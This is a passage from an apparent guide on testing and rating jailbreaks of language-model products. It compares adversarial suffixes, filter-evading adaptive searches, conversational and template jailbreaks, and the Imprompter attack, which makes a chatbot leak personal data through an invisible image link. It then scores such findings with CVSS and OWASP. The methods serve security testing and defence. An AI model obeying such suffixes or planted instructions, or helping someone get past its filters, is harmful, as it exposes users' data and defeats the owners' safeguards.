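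Legitimate users often send unusual text. A shop's customers paste in order numbers, web addresses and error messages, and programmers paste in code. A filter built mainly on English may also treat other languages as gibberish. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 test requests and found that their filter rejected 0.3% in English, 29.0% in German, 37.7% in French and 68.7% in Finnish. They describe the rates as relatively low for most languages with simple word forms, but a shop with many German or French customers could not use the filter in this form. The filter rejected almost no Chinese, Japanese or Korean requests, but this does not show whether it would catch a suffix in those languages.

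An attacker can respond by making the suffix more probable. They can keep the existing search and discard every candidate that would fail the filter, instead of switching to a method that produces coherent text, such as Turbal and colleagues'.

### Attacks that have to pass the filter

Boreiko and colleagues tested how well this simpler approach works. They wanted to compare attacks under the same restrictions, because earlier papers had each measured success, readability and computing effort differently.

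Their filter uses an n-gram model, which predicts a token from a fixed number of preceding tokens, based on how often sequences occur in text. They counted pairs of tokens in one trillion tokens of web pages, books, scientific papers, forum posts and code. A token's probability is the number of times it follows the previous token, divided by the number of times the previous token occurs. They add one to each pair's count so that an unseen pair doesn't get a probability of zero. The filter slides an eight-token window along the message and blocks it if the perplexity reaches 38,276, a threshold that lets through 99.9% of natural text. The model is a lookup table, so it takes little compute and gives the same score whichever language model it protects.

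The evaluation covered five attacks on ten open models, using 300 harmful requests and always with Llama 2's safety-oriented system prompt. Each attack was run in its original form and in a form adapted to the filter. The table gives the average share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Attack | How it builds the input | No filter | Filter, original attack | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
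| PRS | Random token swaps inside a handwritten template | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | Swaps guided by gradients | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a readable opening with a language model's help | 22% | 16% | 19% |
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | Adds tokens that are likely under the target model | 10% | 9% | 10% |

The filter stopped almost every unadapted GCG and PRS string, which should help an owner worried about copied suffixes. It was much less effective against an attacker who knew about the filter and searched for suffixes that would pass it. With adaptation, the median score of the PRS suffixes on Llama-2-7B fell from about 12 million to 36,045, just under the threshold. The adapted strings still read like scrambled English, so a human reader would notice them even though they passed the filter.

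Boreiko and colleagues found many success rates lower than earlier papers had reported. For suffixes that each targeted one request on Llama-2-7B, they measured 36% without the filter, whereas Zou and colleagues had reported 56%. Boreiko and colleagues used different requests, a different judge and a different system prompt. They conclude that the success rates of most attacks stay below 50% on safety-trained models.

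Optimised attacks still outperformed those written by language models. Most of this lead comes from PRS, which uses the probability of a target token and no gradients. Adapted GCG beat AutoDAN by only five percentage points on average and lost to it on Gemma-2-2B and Starling-7B. GCG's lead over PAIR was larger, but PAIR used Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model, for just three rounds of rewriting. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for automated search in general than for gradients.

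The PRS results also limit what a failed GCG test can prove. Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B resisted every transferred suffix in Meade and colleagues' main tests, but unfiltered PRS succeeded on 82% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 46% of requests to Gemma-7B. A tester who tries only GCG may report that a product resists optimised strings when it is vulnerable to those found by another search method.

Boreiko and colleagues measured the computation an attack needs in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), including those of any helper model. In a smaller test on Llama-2-7B with 50 requests, PRS succeeded on 90% without a filter, using a median of 3.42 × 10¹⁶ operations. With the n-gram filter, it succeeded on 62% and used 5.17 × 10¹⁶. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible speed for one data-centre processor, these attacks would take about six and nine minutes. A filter that used Llama-2-7B's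 own perplexity raised the count to 2.34 × 10¹⁷ operations, or 39 minutes, but left the success rate at 62%. They argue that this only makes attacks slower to find. Their measure doesn't account for copying a ready-made string, which needs no new computation.

A stricter threshold stops more attacks but blocks more normal text. When the filter passed only 95% of natural text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama-2-7B. That setting would block about one normal text in twenty, which the client has to weigh against the added protection. Allowing for code involves a similar trade-off. The n-gram model counted code as natural text, which should reduce false alarms for programmers, but on most of the models the adapted GCG and PRS strings drew heavily on token pairs from code.

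### Fifty attempts on the live product

A tester has to send the suffix through the same interface as a user, because the rest of the product can affect the result. Even a text box that trims spaces or converts unusual characters can break a suffix, because the model then receives different tokens from the ones the search found.

A tester who has an exact copy of the weights still needs to test the suffix on the live product. Boreiko and colleagues noticed that generating replies in batches with a less precise number format could greatly reduce the success of optimised attacks. These settings cause small numerical differences that rarely matter in ordinary conversation but may stop a suffix from working. The 90% success rate on product B is convincing because the tester measured it on the company's assistant and not just on the downloaded copy.

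On product A, S succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts, or 6%. The usual textbook interval, 6% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from −0.6% to 12.6%, and a negative success rate is impossible. The Wilson interval handles small counts better:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from about 2% to 16%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 6%, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is

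1 − 0.94²⁰ ≈ 71%

The same calculation gives about 33% at the lower end of the interval and 97% at the upper end. A report that gives only the 71% overstates the certainty of a result based on fifty attempts.

The tester also needs to send the same request without S as a control. In Zou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 answered 8% of the harmful requests with no suffix. If the bare request sometimes works on A, S may have contributed nothing. Even fifty failures without S would leave some doubt, because if S made no difference, three successes in those hundred attempts would all fall among the fifty with S about 12% of the time. The shop still has three harmful replies to explain, but it cannot yet be confident that the suffix caused them.

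A perplexity filter gives the same text the same score every time. If A has one that checks every message, the three successes mean it let S through in all fifty attempts. The other 47 would then have failed because the model refused or a check blocked its reply. A failed attempt elsewhere might have been stopped by the input filter, which would show that the filter works but not whether the suffix transfers. The tester should ask the client for logs that distinguish these cases.

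### When attempts are not independent

The 71% figure holds only if each attempt is independent. Many products choose among likely tokens at random, so repeated inputs produce different replies. With random choice switched off, the same input produces nearly the same reply every time, so fifty repeats provide little more information than one. Caching replies has the same effect. Attempts also stop being independent if the product's owner blocks the account after a few suspicious messages, because every later attempt then fails for the same reason.

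Suppliers may also run several versions of a model at once. If 10% of A's visitors reach an older version on which S works 60% of the time, and S never works on the newer version, the average is still 6%. But a visitor who always reaches the same version and tries 20 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because nine visitors in ten can never succeed. The tester can check for this by spreading attempts over several accounts, days and network addresses and seeing whether the successes cluster.

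Repeating one request also doesn't show whether the suffix works on others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* computed 1,200 suffixes on Gemma-2-2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most of the suffixes worked on at least 2% of the requests. The invented test used one request fifty times, so its 6% is a share of attempts and can't be compared with Zou and colleagues' rates, which are shares of requests. To estimate how much harmful material S could extract from A, the tester would need a varied set of requests and several attempts at each.

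### After a model update

A suffix can stop working when an update changes the weights, the system prompt or the filters. Boreiko and colleagues expect developers to patch ready-made strings in newer models. The supplier of product A can update it without telling the shop, so a finding may be out of date by the time the shop reads it. Product B keeps the same weights until the company replaces them, so S is likely to work for longer there, although a change in the software that runs the model could still affect it. The report should give the test date and, if the supplier discloses it, the exact model version.

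A retest needs enough attempts to detect a rare success. If S still worked 6% of the time on A, fifty attempts would all fail only 4.5% of the time. At a true rate of 2%, which is also consistent with the original result, they would all fail 36% of the time. The tester would need 149 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success at that rate.

A clean retest covers only S. To learn whether the update made A harder to attack in general, the tester has to run a new search and send the resulting strings to the updated product.

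## Comparison with manual and conversational jailbreaks

Suffix S and conversation M both got product A to answer a request that it should refuse. One success with either does the same harm, since it shows the visitor the same kind of text. The findings can still deserve different ratings, because the attacks differ in how much work they take, who can repeat them and how long they keep working.

### Properties that differ

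| Property | Suffix S | Conversation M |
|---|---|---|
| Effort to find | A search on a model whose weights are available | A person's time and some practice |
| Effort to reuse | One paste | Eight messages, which a script can send |
| Reliability on A | 6% of attempts | 40% of attempts |
| Breadth | Unknown beyond one request, though some suffixes cover many | One request, but a person can rewrite it for others |
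| Readability | Gibberish, which filters and people can notice | Looks like ordinary customer traffic |
| Live conversation | Not needed | Needed, and the product must remember earlier turns |
| After disclosure | Easy to block, and a replacement needs a new search | Exact wording is easy to block, but a paraphrase may work |

Many handwritten jailbreaks are templates with a slot for the request, so they can work on as wide a range of requests as a universal suffix. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one subject, such as chemical weapons. They found hundreds that met this standard on some commercial models without computing a gradient.

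They also adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected suppliers to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. Blocking the string S would stop everyone who had merely copied it, but blocking the exact text of M would stop only those who didn't think to rephrase it.

Neither gradient-derived jailbreaks nor manual and conversational ones transfer reliably to other models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents. Zou (2025), one of the inventors of GCG, says in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that 15% to 50% of attacks from these competitions also work on other models.

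### Matching the budget, the judge and the target

Suppose a report states that GCG succeeded on 5% of a benchmark's 240 requests, and that an expert jailbroke the client's product within an hour. These results don't establish that the expert is more dangerous, because 5% of 240 is 12 successes and the expert may have had only one. The expert also chose the request, read each reply and changed course when something failed. A fair comparison requires the same budget, judge and target for both attacks.

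In the invented results for A, M does far better than S when both get the same number of attempts, but no better when both get the same number of messages. Assuming independent attempts, five attempts give S a 27% chance of at least one success and M a 92% chance. With 40 messages each, S gets 40 attempts and M gets five, and both have about a 92% chance.

Published figures change just as much with the number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attackers succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15, and against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 2.0% of the time within 15. Comparing Sol's one-attempt rate with Opus 5's 15-attempt rate would make the models look nearly equal, although their rates within 15 attempts differ by a factor of ten.

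Calculating the success rate at one attempt budget from the rate at another is also unreliable. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's success rates for an older model as 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would be about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. The lower reported rates suggest that some test situations resist nearly every attack, so extra attempts on them rarely succeed.

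The number of judges who must agree that a jailbreak succeeded can change which model ranks as more vulnerable. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five models from different companies judge every suspected jailbreak of three Anthropic models. When two votes were enough to confirm a jailbreak, Claude Opus 4.8 was slightly more vulnerable than Claude Fable 5.1 (9.91% of attempts compared with 9.75%). When all five judges had to agree, Fable 5.1 was three times as vulnerable as Opus 4.8 (4.11% compared with 1.37%).

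A crude judge can also skew the comparison toward one kind of attack. Franco read a sample of jailbreaks that all five judges had confirmed on Fable 5.1, and found that roughly a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing before giving the harmful content. A judge that checks for refusal phrases would miss many of these, and would count too many suffixes as successes when they produce only a compliant opening. A tester who compares S with M should therefore have the same person read the full replies to both, preferably without knowing which attack produced them.

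Matching the target means sending both attacks to the same version of the complete product, instead of running GCG on the bare model and the conversation on the live interface.

### Human testers against hardened models in 2024

The best-known direct comparison is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024). It tested three versions of the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist jailbreaks, using the RR, LAT and DERTA methods. Six automated attacks and a team of paid testers tried to obtain answers to the same 240 harmful requests. Two of the automated attacks, GCG and its predecessor AutoPrompt, used gradients computed on the defended model.

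The testers saw only a chat window. Each had up to 30 minutes per request, and a second tester started over if the first got only part of an answer. Human reviewers checked the claimed successes and sometimes called in a third tester. A success counted only if GPT-4o also classified the reply as harmful. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded.

| Defence | Human testers | GCG | AutoPrompt | Any of the six automated attacks |
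|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 23.8% | 68.3% |

The testers did much better than GCG, even though only GCG had access to the model's weights, but Li and colleagues warn against reading the results as a one-to-one comparison. The testers could spread an attack over several messages, and about 92% of their successes on these requests took more than one. The automated attacks were limited to a single message. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the testers' advantage came from their skill and how much from the longer conversations.

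Li and colleagues also estimate that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, which ran with default settings. The average successful attempt took 13.9 minutes on RR and 12.6 on DERTA, but these averages leave out time spent on failures. If each failed request took a full half-hour, testers spent about 42 minutes per success on RR and 17 on DERTA. Most testers had already attacked at least three leading models, so a beginner would probably have needed longer.

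A fourth defence, CYGNET, shows why a tester can't predict human success from automated results. Its developers had reported that GCG and other automated attacks never succeeded, yet Li and colleagues' testers succeeded on 70.4% of requests, a higher rate than on RR. The two teams may have used different system prompts, so the gap is approximate. CYGNET's website ended a conversation once the defence detected harmful content, but the API let testers continue, which raised their success rate to 77.5%.

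The testers' comments suggest that people succeed partly by changing tactics. To break CYGNET, one tester relied on "opposite day", a game in which the model has to say the reverse of what it means. The trick hardly ever worked on LAT, so the tester asked that model for a "trolling" tone instead. An attacker with a finished suffix can't adjust this way.

Conversational jailbreaks are less effective when the answer requires expertise. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues used a model trained to unlearn hazardous biology. The testers, who had no technical background in biosecurity, could spend as long as they liked on any of 43 questions, for a total of 240 hours, but succeeded less often than against the other defences. Their success rate was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six automated attacks combined.

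These results come from small models with 2024 defences and no filters. They support the claim that a patient person can still jailbreak a product that resists GCG, but the percentages are weak evidence about the products companies rent today.

### Templates and model-written attacks in 2026

Timm and colleagues, mainly from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested commercial models in June and July 2026. They collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example as the missing chapter of an invented technical manual. Another 21 add elements such as a persona or a false claim of authority, 17 transform the text or turn it into an image, and six are fixed follow-up messages.

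A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester assembled 500 more. Each jailbreak was first tried on eight harmful requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. Those that worked on at least half of the requests in a subject were tried on 24 others, and those that passed again were tried on the full set of 72. Three automated judges checked whether each reply complied, addressed the request and contained enough of the harmful content.

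| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random | Among 500 from the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, about 6% of the random combinations were universal in at least one subject, compared with 77% of the expert's combinations. Knowing which techniques tend to work therefore mattered more than running a large search. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports that finding a universal jailbreak for only cyber requests cost $24 on Grok 4.5. For the two models where none was found, it estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

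The dollar figures leave out the work of building FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are more useful for ranking models than for estimating a criminal's expenses. The counts are probably too low, because the automated judges missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels. If they missed the same share everywhere, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fail the test for universality.

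The zeros also don't rule out working combinations, because finding none in 1,000 random combinations is consistent with a true share of up to about 0.4%. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so hundreds of thousands could still work.

Timm and colleagues tested no gradient-based attacks. They left out GCG and every other method that repeatedly adjusts an attack to a particular target, because running such a search across so many requests would have cost too much. They note that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The failure of 1,500 templates on Fable 5 therefore gives no reason to think that an optimised suffix would also fail, although an attacker would have to compute the suffix on a surrogate model.

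The same report defines the FAR.AI Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the 67 techniques reliably produces harmful help in the five subjects. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use, so a model that fails could have been better protected, while one that passes may still have other weaknesses. Version 1.0 covers only fixed attacks. A suffix finding like S cannot show whether a model meets the standard. M was a fixed attack, since the tester sent the same eight messages each time, so it would be covered if it used these techniques on a request in one of the five subjects.

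Franco's study for the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, first published in June 2026, let the attacker learn from refusals. An uncensored open-weight model wrote the attacks for 7,826 harmful requests and received only the text the target returned. Franco counted a jailbreak when at least four of the five judges agreed. A later revision added Fable 5.1. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

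| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP: a branching search that rewrites the request after each reply | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR: several parallel lines of rewriting | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| PAP: one persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| H4RM3L: fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-plays | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |

None of these attacks used gradients either. PAIR covered only part of the list, so its rates are less comparable with the others. The H4RM3L row also understates that attack's success, because Franco tried six disguises on every request and counted each as a separate attempt. If its 80 successes on Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, the attack worked on 1.0% of requests, which is still far below TAP's rate.

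On Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, just over half of TAP's successes came at the first step. On Fable 5.1, a single persuasive message did almost as well as the whole search. Fable 5 had resisted such messages well, though Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1, which may explain part of the change. A newer version of a model may be easier to jailbreak with plain language, so a retest of product A after an update should include M as well as S.

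Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while Franco confirmed 393 successes with TAP alone. These results are compatible because Timm and colleagues looked for one template that works on most requests in a subject, while Franco's attacker wrote a new prompt for each request and usually failed. The requests also differed, since Franco's included insults and misinformation. On cybersecurity, Franco's closest match to a subject Timm and colleagues tested, TAP succeeded on only 0.6% of requests to Fable 5.

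The evidence on gradient-derived jailbreaks is thus older and narrower than the evidence on plain-language ones. Li and colleagues compared GCG with human attackers on small models, and Boreiko and colleagues compared it with model-written attacks on ten open models. The two 2026 studies show how few resources someone needs to jailbreak some commercial models without gradients, but they can't show how much a gradient search would add.

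### Text planted for an agent

Conversation M can't be used unchanged on product C. A stranger who emails the company gets one chance to influence the agent and may never see its response. The victim is also different, because the attack harms the employee or customer whose data the agent handles. These conditions remove the main advantage of a conversation and raise the possibility that gibberish could help the attacker.

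Fu, Li and colleagues (2024) built an attack around that possibility in *Imprompter*. They imagined a job applicant who finds a prompt online that claims to improve cover letters. The prompt is unreadable, so the applicant can't tell what it does before pasting it into a chatbot with the letter. The chatbot then collects personal details from the conversation and puts them into the web address of an invisible image. When the browser tries to load the image, it sends the details to the attacker, and the applicant sees an empty reply.

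The search was harder than GCG's, which only has to get the model to begin an answer. In this attack, the model must write a command with exact syntax and fill in details that the attacker doesn't know in advance. Fu and colleagues therefore used a more demanding target. They also added a term to the search that favoured text whose purpose a reader could not guess.

Fu and colleagues computed the strings on open-weight models and sent them to products built on those models, including Mistral's chatbot Le Chat. This resembles product B, where the attacker has the weights, more than product A. The attack on Le Chat produced the image command every time, and about 80% of the details it extracted were correct. Fu and colleagues summarise this as a success rate of nearly 80%, but that figure measures the accuracy of the stolen data, so it isn't comparable to the percentage of attempts that succeed.

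Mistral removed the channel the attack depended on. Dataconomy's *Your AI chatbot could be leaking your secrets* (2024) reports that the company told WIRED it had fixed the flaw, and that the researchers confirmed it had disabled the feature. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, describes the fix as restricting images in replies. That change also stops a handwritten injection from leaking data the same way, so the fix would have been the same if the string had been readable.

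Unreadable text hides the attacker's purpose, but a reader can still see that something is odd. An employee who opens an email to C and sees a line of symbols may take it for a damaged attachment, whereas a sentence telling the agent to forward customer records would alarm them. But the attacker has simpler ways to deceive the employee, such as white text on a white background, which hides a manually written instruction completely. Gibberish therefore helps most when a person has to handle the text and decide to use it, as in Fu and colleagues' example, and least when the agent reads the email before anyone else does.

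Recent measurements suggest that attackers can succeed without optimised text. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a public competition run by Gray Swan with several AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Participants tried to take over agents through content the agents read, without the user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model was vulnerable to some of them.

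Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, takes its attacks from such competitions. According to the news site iAfrica, attackers with 15 tries succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The choice of model could therefore matter more to the owner of C than whether an attacker writes by hand or computes a string. The tracker does not measure the effect of gradients separately.

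Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist and another of GCG's inventors, told reporters that attackers increasingly use long, code-like passages that models treat as genuine instructions. An employee might find these as hard to interpret as a suffix, and an attacker can write them without access to the model's weights. They look more practical against a closed model than the suffixes that transferred to GPT-5 less than 2% of the time in the agent tests described earlier, although no one has tested the two on the same tasks with the same number of tries.

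A model's behaviour in a chat window is also a poor predictor of its behaviour as an agent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely followed injections typed directly into a chat but did so more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. Even if A and C used the same model, the results for S and M on A would not apply to C.

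### When S and M deserve the same rating

On product A, the tester should give S and M the same severity if the replies are equally harmful. If both are already public, their likelihoods are close, since both take about the same number of messages per success. In that case the same overall rating is reasonable, and it would be a mistake to call S "theoretical" because a program found it.

Both jailbreaks currently exist only in the tester's files, but M deserves the higher rating because a visitor could come up with something similar in an afternoon.

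The order could reverse on a different product. An attacker can't hold an eight-turn conversation with a search box that treats each message separately, but can still add a suffix to a single message. A suffix that works on most harmful requests could also deserve a higher rating than a conversation that works on one, if the additional requests lead to worse harm. The tester would first have to measure how many harmful requests the suffix works on in that product.

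For B, the tester has not yet run M, so they can't say which attack is more likely to succeed. Fifty runs of M would show whether an employee needs a suffix. If M works nearly as often as S, the 90% success rate for S shows how fragile the model's refusals are but adds little to the likelihood that someone will get past them.

For C, the rating should depend on what the attacker gets the agent to do. A handwritten email and a computed string are equally severe if both make the agent send out the same customer record. If the handwritten email works, it also determines the likelihood rating, and the tester can report a single weakness, that the agent obeys instructions from strangers, with both texts as evidence. A computed string needs a separate likelihood rating only if it works where handwritten emails fail.

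## Scoring with general vulnerability systems

To decide what to fix first, a client needs to rank a jailbreak against ordinary software flaws. Testers usually do this with a general scoring system, which turns a few judgements about a weakness into a number or a priority. Most of these systems predate language models, and testers can reasonably disagree about how to apply them to an optimised suffix. This disagreement has a limited effect on the score, which usually depends more on what the product can do after a jailbreak than on how the attacker produced the text.

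### How CVSS produces a base score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a weakness from 0 to 10. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security response teams, maintains it. Version 4.0 dates from November 2023, but version 3.1 is simple enough to calculate by hand.

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* builds the base score from two groups of metrics. The exploitability metrics describe how an attacker reaches the weakness:

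- **Attack vector:** whether the attack works across a network or needs local or physical access.
- **Attack complexity:** whether success depends on conditions that the attacker doesn't control.
- **Privileges required:** what access the attacker needs beforehand.
- **User interaction:** whether anybody else has to take part, for example by opening a file.

The impact metrics describe the loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone alters data) and availability (the service stops working). A further metric, scope, records whether the damage reaches something that a different security authority controls. If it doesn't, the formulas are

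Exploitability = 8.22 × vector × complexity × privileges × interaction

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

The base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact subscore is zero, the base score is zero, however easy the attack is.

Each judgement has a fixed value. Being exploitable across a network, needing no privileges and needing no user interaction each count as 0.85. Low complexity counts as 0.77 and high complexity as 0.44. Each kind of loss counts as 0, 0.22 or 0.56.

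Testers record their judgements in a vector, a line of abbreviations in which AC:L, for example, means low attack complexity. A network attack might have low complexity, need no privileges or user interaction, leave scope unchanged, and cause a low loss of confidentiality and integrity. Its exploitability is then 3.887 and its impact 2.514, which add up to 6.401 and round up to a score of 6.5. Changing only the complexity to high lowers the exploitability to 2.221 and the score to 4.8. Both scores are Medium (4.0 to 6.9), below High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 and above).

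### Scores for the three products

The table gives CVSS 3.1 scores for a jailbreak of each invented product, with attack complexity set to low and to high. The scores for B and C apply only if the attack causes the harm described, which the tester has not yet shown for either product.

| Product and harm | Losses | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful text on the visitor's own screen | None | 0.0 | 0.0 |
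| B: an employee reads documents that the assistant should withhold | High confidentiality | 6.5 | 5.3 |
| C: a stranger obtains customer records and sends mail as the company | High confidentiality, high integrity | 9.1 | 7.4 |
| C: the same, with a change of scope | High confidentiality, high integrity | 10.0 | 8.7 |

A visitor who gets product A's chatbot to write something vile has not learned a secret, altered data or interrupted service, so the jailbreak scores 0. FIRST describes a low loss of integrity as the modification of data, and a reply to one visitor does not modify anything the shop stores. The reply therefore does not count as a loss of integrity, even if a tester thinks it damages the chatbot's output. If the jailbreak also reveals private instructions that the shop gave the model, a low loss of confidentiality, with low attack complexity, would raise the score to 5.3.

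Product B scores lower than C partly because the attacker needs a login. FIRST counts only what the attacker gains, so if the employee already has permission to open the documents, B also scores zero.

For product C, the score depends on who controls the customer database and the mail system. FIRST treats a database that serves only one application as part of that application, which leaves the scope unchanged. If the agent shares the company's main customer database with other software, a tester could justify the higher scores in the last row.

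Attack complexity changes C's score by 1.7 points when scope is unchanged. Raising the confidentiality and integrity losses from low to high adds 2.6 points at either level of complexity, and removing both losses reduces the score to zero. Testers who disagree about the attack complexity of suffixes will therefore usually still agree that C ranks first, as long as they agree about what the agent can reach.

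### The dispute over attack complexity

Whether C is Critical or High still depends on complexity, so the tester has to choose a value. Version 3.1 defines an attack as high-complexity if the attacker cannot succeed at will and has to invest measurable effort in preparing or carrying it out against the vulnerable component. A footnote adds that any amount of effort is enough.

A suffix could be scored as high-complexity because somebody has to run a search before the attack can work. Even then, S fails 94% of the time on product A, so the attacker can hardly expect success at will. FIRST's examples of high complexity include repeated attempts to win a race condition (an attack that works only if two events happen in the right order) and overcoming advanced protections against exploits. A tester could compare the first example to repeated attempts with S, and the protections in the second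 to a model's refusals.

The opposing reading is that scoring should start from the finished string, which needs no further preparation. FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker has already found the vulnerability and knows the target well. FIRST also rates an attack as low-complexity if it succeeds repeatably, whatever knowledge the attacker needs. S nearly meets this standard on product B, where it worked on 45 of 50 attempts.

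The two readings differ over what the vulnerability is. If it is the model's general tendency to obey certain strings, the search is part of preparing an attack and counts towards complexity. If it is the model's response to S in particular, the search is how the tester found the vulnerability, which FIRST tells scorers to ignore. Two findings with the same evidence could therefore receive different scores if one is titled "Model accepts optimised suffixes" and the other "Suffix S bypasses refusals".

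FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) narrows attack complexity to the actions an attacker must take to get around built-in security measures, and explicitly excludes the time or number of attempts an attack takes. A new metric, attack requirements, covers deployment or execution conditions that the attacker doesn't fully control, including those that require the attacker to launch an attack several times.

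This means a suffix no longer counts as complex because of the length of the search or its 6% success rate on A. The success rate belongs under attack requirements. Conversation M also fails more often than it succeeds, so a tester who marks requirements as present for S should do the same for M. The metric has only two values, so it cannot distinguish a 6% success rate from a 40% one.

Version 4.0 does not specify whether a model's trained refusals count as a built-in security measure. If they do, almost every jailbreak is high-complexity, even a single sentence that anyone could type, because jailbreaks work by getting around refusals. If the failure of the refusals is itself the vulnerability, a jailbreak is the exploit and can be low-complexity. The second interpretation makes the metric more useful because it reserves the high value for attacks that must also get past another security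 measure.

A perplexity filter is a clearer case. If the product's developer built in the filter and the attacker has to search for a string that passes it, attack complexity is high under version 4.0. If the client added the filter to its own installation, FIRST accounts for it in the environmental metrics, which adjust the score for a particular deployment. Plain-language conversation M would pass the filter without special effort, so the scores for S and M could justifiably differ.

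Secret weights could also raise an attack's complexity to high, because version 4.0 gives that value to attacks that need a secret specific to the target. This doesn't apply to product B, whose model has public weights. It would apply to a private model, but only for an attacker who had to repeat the search.

For S on product B, low complexity is the better choice in both versions, since anyone can download the weights and the string works reliably. On A, the choice doesn't affect the score as long as the impact is zero. For C, the tester has no working attack to score yet. If a later test found one, the tester could report both scores wherever the choice changes the band, and explain in a sentence the reading behind each. FIRST requires anyone who publishes a score to publish the vector too, so that readers can see which judgements produced it.

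### What a base score leaves out

A CVSS base score describes a reasonable worst case for any installation of a product, not one owner's situation. FIRST's user guide for version 3.1 has a section titled "CVSS Measures Severity, not Risk", and severity is only one input to risk.

CVSS doesn't measure the number of customers affected, the money lost or the public reaction. Public reaction is the main harm that a jailbreak of product A could do, so A scores zero even though a jailbreak could harm the shop.

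Version 3.1 accounts for likelihood with optional temporal metrics. One of them, exploit code maturity, multiplies the base score by 1 if reliable attack tools are widely available, by 0.97 if working code exists, by 0.94 for a proof of concept and by 0.91 if the attack is only theoretical. A proof of concept would lower C's score from 9.1 to 8.6. Because the adjustment is small, a suffix that nobody has used scores almost the same as one that criminals share every day.

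The environmental metrics can have a much larger effect. Suppose the company restricts C to sending a few harmless details, and only to addresses already in a customer's record. The tester might then lower both losses from high to low, which reduces the score from 9.1 to 6.5. A penetration tester examines one deployed product and can often make this adjustment with the client, whereas a supplier scoring a model for all its customers cannot.

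In version 4.0, any threat or environmental metrics that the scorer leaves blank default to their most severe values. Scorers should also label each score by the metrics it includes, using CVSS-B for base metrics alone and CVSS-BTE for base, threat and environmental metrics. A client who compares a CVSS-B score for a jailbreak with a CVSS-BTE score for a database flaw may rank them in the wrong order.

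No version has a metric for how many harmful requests a suffix works on. A suffix that works on one request receives the same score as one that works on hundreds if the worst outcome is the same.

### Likelihood and impact in OWASP Risk Rating

OWASP Risk Rating, a method designed for web applications, scores likelihood and impact separately. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, set out its calculation as

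Likelihood = (threat agent + vulnerability) / 2

Impact = (technical impact + business impact) / 2

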